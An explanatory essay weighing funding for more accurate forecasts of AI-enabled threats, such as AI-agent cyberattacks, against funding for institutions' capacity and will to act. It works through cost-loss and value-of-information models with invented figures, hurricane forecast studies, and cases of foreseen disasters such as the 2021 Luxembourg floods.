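# Better forecasts of AI threats or readier institutions: where should the money go?

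## What are the two investments, and what would each of them buy?

An AI-enabled threat is a danger that AI creates or makes worse, such as a cyberattack that software agents carry out on their own or a biological weapon that a novice builds with a chatbot's help. In November 2026 Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five cyberattacks by AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure.

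Foundations and government agencies that pay to reduce harm from AI can invest in forecasts or in responsiveness. Forecasts are statements of how likely an event is within a stated time, and the money would go toward making them more accurate. Responsiveness means that an institution is able to act on a warning and that the people in charge are willing to accept the downsides of acting.

### From signal to action

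An invented example shows where the money goes. Suppose that in March a government laboratory finds that a new AI model, which anyone can download, can break into a replica of a water company's network and reach the pump controls. This finding is a signal. Forecasters combine it with the record of past attacks and estimate a 20% chance that criminals will use such a model to interrupt a water supply somewhere in the country before the end of the year. Nobody at any water company knows about this forecast yet. The national cyber agency has to decide whether 20% justifies an alarm and, if so, send the companies the forecast and a list of the flaws the model exploited. The forecast then becomes a warning, which is useful only if a chief engineer reads it, believes it and can persuade the board. The last stage is action, in which the company patches its software, disconnects the pump controls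 from the internet and rehearses running the pumps by hand.

Money for accuracy improves the signal and the forecast. It pays for harder tests, better sensors on real networks, and forecasters who would have said 5% or 35% if that were closer to the truth. It also helps the agency decide when to issue a warning. Lowering the threshold for a warning raises both the hit rate (the share of real threats that people hear about in advance) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless situations that set off a warning). More accurate forecasts let the agency keep the same hit rate with fewer false alarms.

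Money for responsiveness mainly pays for action, such as putting an engineer on the night shift or drafting a law that lets a regulator order repairs. Either investment could strengthen the step between forecast and action, where someone receives the warning and believes it. A board may trust a warning because the forecasters have a good record, or because its members have known the agency's liaison officer for years.

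Disaster agencies divide the work in much the same way. *What are early warning systems and why do they matter*, a guide from the United Nations' development agency (UNDP), lists knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and "preparedness and response". For cyberattacks, the preparedness has to come well before the warning. The Hacker News reported that in the campaigns Italy's computer security response team observed firsthand, AI agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. A water company that starts recruiting when the warning arrives will be too late for an attack that fast.

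### How people forecast AI threats

The most direct method is to ask a panel of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. In its survey from May and June 2026, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected losses from cyber-enabled crime to rise from the nearly $21 billion that the FBI counted in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, or $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts are conditional, meaning that each applies only if AI progresses at the stated speed.

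A panel's answers depend on how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Suitable experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) turns AI models' test scores into estimates of yearly harm with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Human experts estimated AI's contribution in only one attack scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and language models played the experts in the rest.

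Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward people for being right. Tournaments score their participants, while markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, with the price serving as the crowd's probability. In 2022, one tournament on long-term risks, including AI, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It is less clear that skilled generalists can handle narrow technical questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

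Tournaments and markets also need questions that a referee can settle, which narrows what they forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a crowd-forecasting question, counted only attacks by a state actor on critical infrastructure in a G20 country that happened before 1 July 2026 and caused a measurable disruption, such as a two-hour outage. The Swiss break-ins would not have counted even if they had come earlier, because Switzerland is not in the G20, nobody knows who the attackers were, and the agency reported no major disruption.

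Sixty-seven people forecast on that question, and their final joint estimate was 4%. Accuracy is how close stated probabilities come to what happens, over many forecasts. It is usually measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. No qualifying attack happened, so the crowd's final forecast scored $(0.04 - 0)^2 = 0.0016$; had one happened, it would have scored $(0.04 - 1)^2 \approx 0.92$. A single good score on a rare event is little evidence of skill, because anyone who calls every disaster unlikely will score well until one happens.

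Another approach relies less on opinion and extends a measured trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models hacking tasks, times human experts on some of the same tasks and estimates the rest, and then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The top of the scale depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test is nearly too short for the newest models. The method also forecasts only capability. AISI says the results do not show how these models would perform against defended, real-world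 systems, so someone still has to turn the forecast into a probability of harm, usually by going back to a panel.

Threat intelligence comes from analysts at security companies and government agencies, who study break-ins and the tools that criminals use, and publish what they find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. A week later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is the most recent of the four kinds of evidence, but it is often hard to score. For example, the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) has the UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, without giving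 a probability.

Threat intelligence can also shorten the chain to a few steps. In May 2026 Google reported that its analysts had caught a criminal group with a working exploit, apparently developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google told the vendor, which could check the flaw for itself and had the means to fix it, and a patch followed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack, although SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

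### Capacity and will

Responsiveness has two parts, response capacity and political will, and an institution can have one without the other. Response capacity is the staff, money, legal powers, plans and tools the institution needs to act. Political will is the readiness of those in charge, whether ministers or company boards, to accept the downsides of acting. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*, a history of disaster warning systems, also lists local capacity, financing and political will as separate gaps between warnings and timely action.

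African disaster funds show how will and capacity can exist separately. Every African country has such a fund but can draw on it only after a disaster, according to Gatkuoth Kai, an African Union official quoted by UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk agency. A fund manager who believes a flood forecast and wants to spend before the water rises has the will and the money, but lacks capacity because the law forbids it. The parliament has the power to change that law but has not used it. Kai suggested releasing perhaps 30% of the fund when a warning comes.

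At lower levels, too, people often want to act but lack the capacity. PrepareCenter's *Reaching the Last Mile Webinar4 Recap* (2026) summarises research on extreme heat in Nigeria, flooding in Kenya and Cyclone Freddy in Malawi. In all three places, most people heard the warning, took it seriously and wanted to respond, but many lacked money, suitable infrastructure or clear instructions.

The European Union has built the capacity to restrict AI models, but it is unclear whether it will use it. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Some of the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed named those powers, due to take effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible route to a restriction. Yet the median expert gave only a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial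 release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That figure reflects more than governments' willingness to act, since some panellists expected companies to hold back dangerous models voluntarily, leaving governments less to restrict. A determined government can also use other tools. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released.

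It can be hard to tell from outside whether an organization lacks the capacity to fix a problem or the will. The weaknesses attackers were exploiting in Britain in November included missing authentication and passwords left in code repositories. A company with these weaknesses may have nobody who can fix them, or its board may refuse to pay for the downtime. A grant for engineers would help in the first case but do almost nothing in the second.

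### Two positions on where the money should go

The argument for responsiveness is that some warnings were already good enough to act on. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers to exploit known flaws in systems whose owners had not installed the fixes. On the scale that British assessors use, that phrase means roughly 95% or more. By November 2026 organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by AI agents, and the agency noted that none of the weaknesses was new. Raising the forecast from 95% to 99% would not have fixed any of them. On this view, greater accuracy adds little while warnings go unanswered, and warnings are already plentiful. The agency published another in December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The example is somewhat biased towards this view, though, because companies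 that did patch their systems after the 2025 forecast do not appear in incident reports.

Those who favor forecasting reply that institutions do not act until the people who run them believe the forecast. Acting costs money and interrupts services, so a minister who cannot tell a sound warning from a false alarm has good reason to wait. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Decision-makers also grant budgets and legal powers once they agree that the danger is real. If that is right, good forecasts help to produce the capacity that the other side wants to buy directly. The argument also assumes that accuracy leads to credibility, the degree to which recipients believe a source, but ministers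 may never have heard of a forecaster with an excellent record.

The choice between the two investments therefore depends largely on why people who received a warning did nothing. If they doubted the warning, forecasters with a visible track record might have persuaded them. If they believed it but lacked the means to act, as in Malawi, better forecasts would have changed little. Another explanation, from Sarma and colleagues, is that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability what a given decision would change. Greater accuracy would not fix that, but forecasts conditional on each decision might.

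The question is about marginal return, meaning what the next unit of money would add given what funders have already spent. Neither side therefore has to call the other activity worthless. The same question lies behind the 2026 dispute over whether donors should keep funding forecasting. At the invented water company, forecasting could matter more in total, because without the laboratory's signal nobody would have thought about the pump controls. The next million could still do more good as engineers' wages if the forecasters are already competent and the pumping station is unstaffed at night. After a year of hiring, the same million might do more in the laboratory.

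## How can the return on accuracy be compared with the return on response?

To compare the two investments, a funder has to measure both in the same unit. The obvious choice is the harm an investment averts, minus the cost of the precautions people take because of it. Decision analysts value information this way, and meteorologists have a simple version of the method that is easy to extend to the people who receive a forecast.

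### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is the expected gain from deciding with it instead of without it. Ronald Howard worked out how to calculate this in *Information value theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company that submits a sealed bid for a contract. If the company knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it, or stay out if that price would not cover its costs. The most it should pay to learn the rival bid is its expected profit with that information minus its expected profit without it.

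More generally, let $a$ be the action, $\theta$ the unknown state of the world, $U(a,\theta)$ the payoff and $s$ the forecast. Then

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid s]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)].$$

The first term is the average payoff over all the forecasts that might arrive, when the decision-maker sees each forecast and then picks the best action. In the second term, the decision-maker has to pick one action without seeing a forecast.

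If decision-makers always choose the best action, a forecast is worth nothing when no possible result would change what they do, however accurate it is. A forecast's value also can't fall below zero, because they can ignore a useless one. But the case for funding responsiveness assumes that institutions don't always choose the best action.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists apply the idea to a choice with one danger and one precaution. A shopkeeper can spend $C$ on sandbags or risk losing $L$ in a flood. If the chance of a flood is $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so the sandbags are worth buying when $p$ exceeds $C/L$, the cost-loss ratio. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives 0.1 as a typical ratio for people who use weather warnings, which means they should act when the chance of damage is above 10%.

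A shopkeeper who relies on warnings pays $C$ after every warning, whether or not a flood follows, and loses $L$ whenever a flood comes without one. If the hit rate is $h$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, a share $ph$ of all periods brings a correct warning and a share $(1-p)f$ brings a false one. Compared with never buying sandbags, the warnings therefore save, on average,

$$phL - C\,[ph + (1-p)f].$$

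Stephenson shows that the saving is positive only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{C}{L-C}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The required ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate rises as the danger gets rarer. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and a flood in one period out of 30, the hit rate has to be more than 3.2 times the false-alarm rate. If the flood comes in one period out of 1,000, it has to be more than 111 times as high, so a system that catches 70% of floods must give false alarms in less than 0.63% of the dry periods. But if the rarer flood is also about 33 times as destructive, the cost-loss ratio falls along with the probability, and the required ratio returns to roughly 3. A forecaster of AI catastrophes may therefore face an easier standard than the low probabilities suggest, provided that the precaution stays cheap relative to the catastrophe.

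### Adding the people who receive the warning

In the cost-loss model, every warning leads to action and the action prevents the whole loss. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004), dropped the first assumption by adding a compliance rate, the probability that people act when they get a warning. The model below keeps that rate, written as $r$, and adds $e$, the share of the loss that action averts. It is only an illustration with invented numbers:

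$$V = r\,\big[\,p\,h\,e\,L - C\,(p\,h + (1-p)\,f)\,\big]$$

$V$ is the average yearly gain from the warnings, $r$ represents political will, and $e$ represents response capacity. The invented water company and the national cyber agency that warns it might have the following values, with money in thousands of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | chance of an attack in a given year | 0.1 |
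| $L$ | loss from an attack if the company does nothing | 1,000 |
| $C$ | cost of acting, such as running the pumps by hand for some weeks | 60 |
| $h$ | hit rate: share of real attacks that the agency warns of | 0.7 |
| $f$ | false-alarm rate: share of harmless years in which it warns anyway | 0.2 |
| $e$ | share of the loss that acting averts | 0.5 |
| $r$ | chance that the company acts on a warning | 0.2 |

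Without a forecast, the company should do nothing, because acting every year would cost 60 and avert an average loss of only 50. $V$ measures how much a forecast improves on doing nothing.

If the company acted on every warning, it would avert losses of $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 1000 = 35$ a year. Warnings arrive in 25% of years (7% correct and 18% false), so acting on them all would cost $0.25 \times 60 = 15$ a year, leaving a gain of 20. But the company acts on only one warning in five, so $V = 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. At that response rate, a perfect forecast, with every attack caught and no false alarms, would raise $V$ to 8.8, while acting on every warning from the current forecast would raise it to 20.

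### What ten more points would add

Few grants buy perfection, so the marginal returns matter more. Differentiating $V$ with respect to each of the four things that money can improve gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial h} = r\,p\,(eL - C) = 8.8 \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial f} = -\,r\,(1-p)\,C = -10.8$$

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial e} = r\,p\,h\,L = 14 \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial r} = p\,h\,e\,L - C\,(p\,h + (1-p)\,f) = 20$$

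A change of ten percentage points is worth a tenth of each figure. The first column of numbers below shows these gains, and the other two show the gains if the company acts on 60% of warnings, or if the yearly chance of an attack is 5%.

| Ten-point improvement | Original example | $r = 0.6$ | $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate ($h$) | 0.88 | 2.64 | 0.44 |
| Lower false-alarm rate ($f$) | 1.08 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
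| More capacity ($e$) | 1.40 | 4.20 | 0.70 |
| More will ($r$) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

In the original example, will ranks first, largely because the company has so little of it. Raising will from 20% to 30% means acting on 50% more warnings, while raising the hit rate from 70% to 80% catches only about 14% more attacks. Each point of accuracy becomes more valuable as the company acts more often, and improving the hit rate becomes worth more than improving will once $r$ exceeds $20/44$, or about 0.45.

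*Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, measures a forecast's value as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. If the company always complied, the agency's forecast would save 20 and a perfect one 44, so its score is 0.45, the same as the threshold. More generally, when doing nothing is the best policy without a forecast, a point of hit rate is worth more than a point of will once the chance of acting exceeds the existing forecast's score.

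In the choice between accuracy and capacity, however, $r$ multiplies both and cancels out. A ten-point increase in hit rate is worth 63% as much as a ten-point increase in capacity, whether the company acts on every warning or on one in fifty.

A funder also has to know what the points cost. At $r = 0.2$, accuracy is still the better buy if ten points of hit rate cost less than 44% of what ten points of will cost. That could easily be true, because every company can use the same forecast, while someone may have to win over each board separately. If the better forecast costs 50 times as much as ten points of will at a single company, it becomes the better buy once 114 similar companies receive the warnings. Spending on will can also reach every company at once, for instance by paying to draft a law that requires them all to act.

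The last column shows that the ranking should not be trusted too much, because it depends on the chance of an attack. Halving that chance puts the will to respond in last place, and cutting false alarms becomes worth almost three times as much. Below a 3.75% chance, this forecast would do harm, because responding to false alarms would cost more than the damage averted. More will to respond would then only increase the losses, so a company that ignores most warnings may have a good reason.

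### If better forecasts also make people act

The calculation so far has changed accuracy and will separately, but those who favour forecasting expect better accuracy to raise will by making the agency more credible. Ten more points of hit rate would raise the value of full compliance from 20 to 24.4. Ten more points of will would instead bring $V$ to 6. For the better forecast to match this, $r$ has to reach $6/24.4$, or about 0.246. The two investments are therefore worth the same if the better hit rate also raises will by about 4.6 points, so that the company acts on almost a quarter of warnings instead of a fifth.

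Whether accuracy has this effect in practice is an empirical question. In the model's example, harmless years are so much more common than attacks that a false-alarm rate of 20% makes 18 of every 25 warnings false, or 72%. Raising the hit rate by ten percentage points would lower that share only to 69%, while cutting the false-alarm rate by ten points would lower it to 56%. If the company's managers judge the agency by the warnings they remember, money spent on avoiding false alarms probably buys more credibility than money spent on detecting more attacks.

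Roulston and Smith studied this problem through Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. They priced the villagers' wasted hour at $60 and the sheep at $600, which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one, even if up to nine in ten cries are false. But the villagers stopped coming well before that. Roulston and Smith then let compliance fall as warnings became more frequent. In the simplest version of their model, when a precaution costs very little, forecasters should wait until they are about 58% sure, whereas the standard model would have them warn at almost any sign of danger. At the time, Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings.

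The 58% depends on a curve that Roulston and Smith assumed, and they describe the real relationship between warnings and compliance as poorly understood. A higher threshold also means that many real dangers arrive without a warning. Choosing the best threshold helps least in the cases that worry people most about AI. When events were rare and recipients were very intolerant of false alarms, it reduced expected costs by less than 5%. Such recipients respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters of rare events can hardly ever give.

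### When the forecast is worth nothing

Now suppose the precaution costs 10 instead of 60, perhaps because the company has found a cheap way to run its pumps without connecting the controls to the internet. Taking the precaution every year averts 50 on average and costs 10, for a gain of 40. Taking it only after a warning gains at most $35 - 2.5 = 32.5$, with perfect compliance. $V$ would still be positive, because it measures the gain over doing nothing, but the sensible alternative is now to take the precaution every year.

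In a year without a warning, the chance of an attack is still 4%. Taking the precaution then averts an average loss of 20, twice what it costs, so the company should act whatever the agency forecasts. By Howard's definition, the value of the information is zero. Improving the forecast would also be worth nothing unless the hit rate rose from 70% to more than 85%, because only then could the company safely skip the precaution in years without a warning. Even a perfect forecast would add only 9, by sparing the company an unnecessary precaution in nine years out of ten. It is still worth paying to make the company more willing to act. If it is as reluctant to adopt a permanent precaution as it is to act on warnings, each ten-percentage-point increase in its chance of adopting one adds 4.

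The forecast is also worthless when precautions are very expensive. After a warning, the chance of an attack is 28%, so acting averts an average loss of 140, and a company should not act if doing so costs more than that. The agency's forecast can improve decisions only if acting costs between 20 and 140. It is worth most when acting costs 50, because a company without a forecast would then have no reason to prefer either choice.

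Before paying for more accuracy, a funder should ask which close decision a better forecast could change. The funder doesn't need a better forecast to justify no-regret measures, which are defences clearly worth having whatever the forecast.

### Complements and substitutes

Because $r$ multiplies everything else in the formula, accuracy and will are complements, meaning each raises the return on the other. Raising the hit rate and will by ten points each adds 3.32, compared with 2.88 for the sum of their separate gains. The difference is small here but decisive at the extremes. If nobody acts on warnings, perfecting them achieves nothing. If the agency issues warnings at random, a company that acts on them loses money, because acting without real information costs 60 and averts 50.

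Because the formula multiplies accuracy by response, extra money does the most good when spent on whichever factor is low and cheap to raise, which need not mean an even split. People who disagree about how often institutions act on good warnings will draw opposite conclusions from the same formula.

Some spending on response is instead a substitute for forecasting. Spare pumps and offline backups reduce the loss whether or not anyone gives a warning. If they halve $L$ to 500, the company's expected loss falls by 50 a year. The warnings, which would have been worth 20 with full compliance, are now worth only 2.5. Paying for such defences first therefore lowers the value of forecasting, whereas paying first for an emergency team that waits for warnings raises it.

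### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out warning time, although $e$ depends on it. A company with a week's notice can bring in staff and rehearse, but with an hour's notice it may only have time to unplug a cable. Forecasts are usually less accurate the further ahead they are made, so an agency may have to accept a lower hit rate to give people time to use the warning. Capacity that works quickly, such as a switch that isolates the pumps, reduces the need for that trade-off.

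Unlike floods, attackers also adapt. If criminals see one water company disconnect its controls, they may attack another, so part of the harm counted in $V$ as averted has only moved. They may instead give up, which would be a success, but anyone scoring the agency would record a false alarm because no attack followed the warning. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes how the behaviour of several players depends on what they know about one another as well as about the world. In such a setting, information can hurt the person who has it. For example, attackers who learn that the company relaxes its precautions whenever the agency issues no warning can wait until then to attack.

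The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing a billion dollars as equal to a certain loss of ten million, which most governments would not. Attitudes to risk also affect how the value of information should be measured. Economists may use the increase in expected utility or the highest price someone should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility in comparisons where risk attitude is important.

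Stephenson shows that aversion to large losses changes which warning system is best. In an example with 30 forecasts and a danger that strikes in one period out of 30, a false-alarm rate of 8% minimised the average loss. A rate of 23% was best for minimising the large losses that a user suffers only in bad runs. On the accuracy curve he assumed, moving from 8% to 23% raises the hit rate from a little under half to about three quarters. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe should therefore accept many more false alarms, though these will strain the patience of the people who have to respond.

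Estimating $p$, $h$ and $f$ is the hardest part, because a new kind of attack has no long record to draw on. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide, since a board that ignores routine alerts might still act on a call from a minister. Changing $p$ from 10% to 5% reversed the ranking, so the model is more useful for finding which unknowns matter than for deciding where a particular grant should go.

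### A measured case: hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes provide data on what accuracy is worth when people are already able to respond. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024, revised February 2026), Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. They reconstructed the official forecasts for each county from one to three days before landfall and compared them with the actual winds, the damage, and government spending before and after the storm.

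They first checked whether anyone acted on the forecasts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for protective work such as evacuations and temporary levees. Counties with forecast winds above 30 metres per second, close to hurricane force, received $36 million more for such work than counties with forecasts below 5. Counties with forecasts of 20 to 25 metres per second received only $4 million more. FEMA does not record when the work took place, so some of it may have been done after the storm, but their checks suggest that this does not explain the result.

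Molina and Rudik next examined forecast errors. Severe storms are harder to forecast and also do more damage, so they compared counties that had similar wind and rain but forecasts of different quality. They also controlled for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state during a given hurricane. Where forecasters had underestimated the wind by 8 to 10 metres per second, a county suffered about $220 million more damage and needed over $20 million more for recovery. This suggests that forecasts led to useful protection, since errors should otherwise have made no difference to the damage.

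To put a price on accuracy, they extended the cost-loss model so that people can choose how much protection to buy. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the forecast error, and $\beta$ is the amount by which damage and recovery costs rise with each unit of squared error, then the marginal value of reducing $\sigma$ is $2\sigma\beta$. This value can be calculated without data on the precautions people take, which nobody records in full. In counties hit by hurricane-force winds, $\beta$ was about $5.5 million and $\sigma$ averaged 1.4 metres per second, so reducing the standard deviation by one metre per second would be worth about $15.5 million per county and hurricane. In counties with weaker winds, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

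Errors in wind-speed forecasts shrank by about 0.4% a year until 2007, when the government began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, and by 3% a year after that. Molina and Rudik calculated what the 26 later hurricanes would have cost if forecasts had kept improving at the old rate, and found that the faster improvement had reduced total costs by 19%, or $2 billion per hurricane. The programme's budget from 2009 to 2019 totalled about $250 million, an eighth of the estimated average saving per hurricane.

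That ratio somewhat overstates the programme's return, because better satellites and observations also contributed, and other budgets paid for much of that work. It is also an average over past spending, so the next $250 million could return far less. The estimated saving has also changed considerably. In December 2023 Molina and Rudik had put it at $5 billion per hurricane. But the return would still be large even if the saving were much smaller.

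Molina and Rudik did not count injuries, and they could not directly measure the cost of precautions against winds that never came. Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson have built a model that includes injuries, evacuation costs and the long-term consequences of forecast errors, according to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* Molina and Rudik found that overestimates slightly reduced damage in their data, but they warn against deliberately inflating forecasts, which could waste money and erode trust.

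The main difficulty for a funder in applying these numbers to AI forecasting is that FEMA was already set up to act on hurricane forecasts. A special team connects forecasters with emergency officials, the president can declare an emergency before the storm arrives, and the federal government normally repays at least 75% of eligible protective costs. In the terms of the model, $r$ is well above zero and $e$ is large enough to show up in the damage figures. The study has no comparison group of hurricanes that struck without these arrangements, so we can't tell from it how much of the $2 billion would remain if officials had ignored the forecasts.

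Emergency response was also changing while the forecasts improved. Emergency declarations before landfall were rare until Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 and became much more common afterwards, so some of the measured return on accuracy may depend on that earlier investment in response. Molina and Rudik also compare their result with an estimate of how much of the extra hurricane damage from climate change the best long-term investment in protective infrastructure would avoid. The forecast improvements avoided about half as much cost, but the comparison leaves out what the forecasts and the infrastructure would each cost.

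## When foreseen disasters were not prevented, was the warning or the response at fault?

Hurricane forecasts helped in a country whose officials were ready to act on them. Historians and disaster researchers have mostly studied catastrophes that were foreseen but not prevented. Many of them blame the failure to act on a warning in time, known as the warning-response gap, on the people who were warned. Their work is the main support for the view that response is the bottleneck. Others have re-examined similar cases and found that the warnings were much weaker than they now look.

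### The cost of believing a warning

George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, argued that whether leaders recognize a danger can depend less on the strength of the signal than on what they expect and what they would face if they believed it. A leader who accepts that an attack is coming faces the "penalty" of having to decide what to do about it, and can postpone that decision by doubting the warning.

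In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South and surprised the United States, despite earlier reports of a military build-up. Washington had withdrawn its combat troops a year before, and in January 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had described a defensive line in the Pacific that excluded South Korea. Officials who believed the reports would have had to reconsider that policy and choose between sending troops back to a country they had judged to be of little military value and letting a friendly government fall. They could put off that choice as long as the reports seemed doubtful.

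President Truman committed ground troops within a week of the invasion, so the will to defend South Korea appeared almost as soon as the attack removed doubt about the threat. We can't tell from this case alone whether a more convincing warning would have had the same effect, or whether only an actual invasion could have justified such an expensive reversal.

If people resist a warning because a hard decision follows from it, funders could pay for planning that settles the decision in advance, which should make the warning easier to believe. A mayor who already has an evacuation plan and a budget for it has less to lose by accepting a flood forecast, so spending on the capacity to respond may also increase the willingness to respond. Some aid agencies already agree in advance which forecast will release money.

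### Weather disasters that forecasters saw coming

Weather disasters offer more cases than wars do, and better records of who forecast what. Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from the past in moving to the future*, reviewed twelve weather disasters between 2000 and mid-2022: the six deadliest, the three costliest (all storms in the US and Puerto Rico) and the three costliest elsewhere. For each, they used published accounts to assess the four parts of a warning system that UNDP lists. They report that a forecast existed in every case and that the largest gaps were in communication and response. They conclude that more accurate forecasts are unlikely to bring major benefits until those gaps are closed.

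Some cases fit that conclusion very well. Cyclone Nargis killed 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. International forecasters had predicted where it would come ashore, and India's government had warned Myanmar's, but little of this reached the public, and there were few shelters. In Somalia, forecasters predicted drought and hunger months before the famine of 2011. By then the two agencies with the most capacity to deliver food had pulled out, and those that remained faced serious legal and reputational risks.

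In other cases a forecast existed but was of little use. Indian forecasters predicted "extremely heavy rains" in Uttarakhand a day before the 2013 flood that killed 6,000 people, but did not say which parts of the state would suffer. Thailand had no real-time flood warning system in 2011, and its agencies kept changing their advice. Seasonal forecasts gave no strong sign of the Russian heatwave of 2010, although short-term forecasts usually predict such heat well. The existence of a forecast therefore does not show that the warning was adequate, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues themselves recommend work on predicting flash floods and rapidly strengthening cyclones earlier.

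Spending on communication is also hard to classify as spending on either forecasts or institutions. Two days before Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 7,000 people in the Philippines in 2013, the national weather agency warned of a storm surge, but many residents did not know what that was. Neither more shelters nor a more precise estimate of the surge would have helped people who saw no reason to take shelter. They needed someone to tell them that the sea would flood their streets. The review recommends such forecasts, which describe the weather's effects instead of the weather itself, and paying for them means paying forecasters.

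### Luxembourg, July 2021

The July 2021 floods in western Europe show how hard it can be to tell where a forecast ends and a response begins. More than 180 people died in Germany. Luxembourg had over 6,500 homes flooded in its costliest disaster on record. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what Luxembourg's authorities knew and when.

Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results shows how likely extreme rain is. The Extreme Forecast Index compares these results with the model's normal climate and summarises the difference in one number. A value of 0.5 is a moderate signal and 0.8 a very strong one. For Luxembourg, the index passed 0.5 by 9 July and reached 0.8 by 11 July, three days before the heaviest rain.

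Luxembourg's emergency plans did not use the index. A red rainfall alert required more than 45 millimetres in six hours or 80 in a day, and the ordinary single-run forecasts for the one official weather station stayed below those thresholds, in the orange range. On 14 July a station about 12 kilometres away recorded 105.8 millimetres, a national record for a single day. A red flood alert required rivers to reach a set level. Flooding began in the early hours of 14 July, the red flood alert came at about 17:15 UTC, and the national crisis unit, which only the prime minister can activate, started work around midnight. The government never sent a mass alert to people's phones.

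A European flood-awareness system had been issuing alerts for the Rhine and the Moselle since 10 July. Its rules excluded river basins smaller than 2,000 square kilometres, so Luxembourg received only an informal notice, less than six hours before the worst of the flood.

Da Costa and colleagues conclude that procedures and divided responsibilities did more harm than technical limits. In an article republished by the University of Reading, Da Costa argues that many warning systems wait for certainty, although forecasts are least certain when preparation would help most. That is persuasive, but in Luxembourg forecasters had the information and no rule allowed them to turn it into a red alert, so for most of that week there was no strong warning for leaders to ignore. The remedy is largely to rewrite the thresholds, which might cost very little but would produce more false alarms. Before making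 0.8 on the index a trigger for action, a government would want to know how often the index reaches 0.8 and no flood follows.

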